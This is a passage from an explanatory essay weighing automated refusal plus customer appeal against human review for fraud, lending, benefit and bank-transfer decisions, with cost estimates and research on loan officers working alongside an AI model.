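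If more than about 54% of genuine customers won their appeals in time to keep the sale, automatic refusal would cost this merchant less than human review. But it would initially turn away 85 genuine customers instead of 10, and most of the saving would come from making customers do the work instead of reviewers. Thieves can also appeal, and if one in ten succeeded, the cost would rise by 4.5 average orders.

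Human review looks better when compared with automatic approval. For every 100 orders, it reduces the cost from the value of 45 average orders to the value of 31, saving about 14% of an order's value per review. The average review takes 51 seconds, including escalations. If staff time costs $1 a minute, each review costs about 85 cents and saves more than it costs on orders above about $6.

Research on lending helps show when reviewers are worth keeping. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used information that is hard to put into a database, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to the algorithm. This fits what Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists.

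Automating the decision and letting customers appeal is therefore better when reviewers have no useful evidence beyond what the model already uses, or no time to look at it. Audits should also show that the model's errors are rare enough, which Deng's tests never did for blocking payments automatically. The customer has to learn of the refusal at once, be able to appeal easily, and get an answer before the refusal does lasting harm, from someone who can consider new evidence. A declined headphones order can meet these conditions if the shop can confirm the purchase through the cardholder's bank within minutes.

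Extra checking is more useful when reviewers can find evidence the model lacks, have time to use it, and are making decisions that an appeal cannot easily put right. Decisions about benefit payments often fit this description, since a family may miss the letter announcing the decision or run out of money before winning an appeal. An agency can reduce that harm by continuing to pay until a person has checked the case.

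Appeals work badly for bank transfers in which a fraudster has deceived the customer. The victim may appeal a correct refusal in good faith, and a bank that made appeals quick and easy would then send the money to the thief. In these cases, the reviewer's time is best spent talking with the customer.
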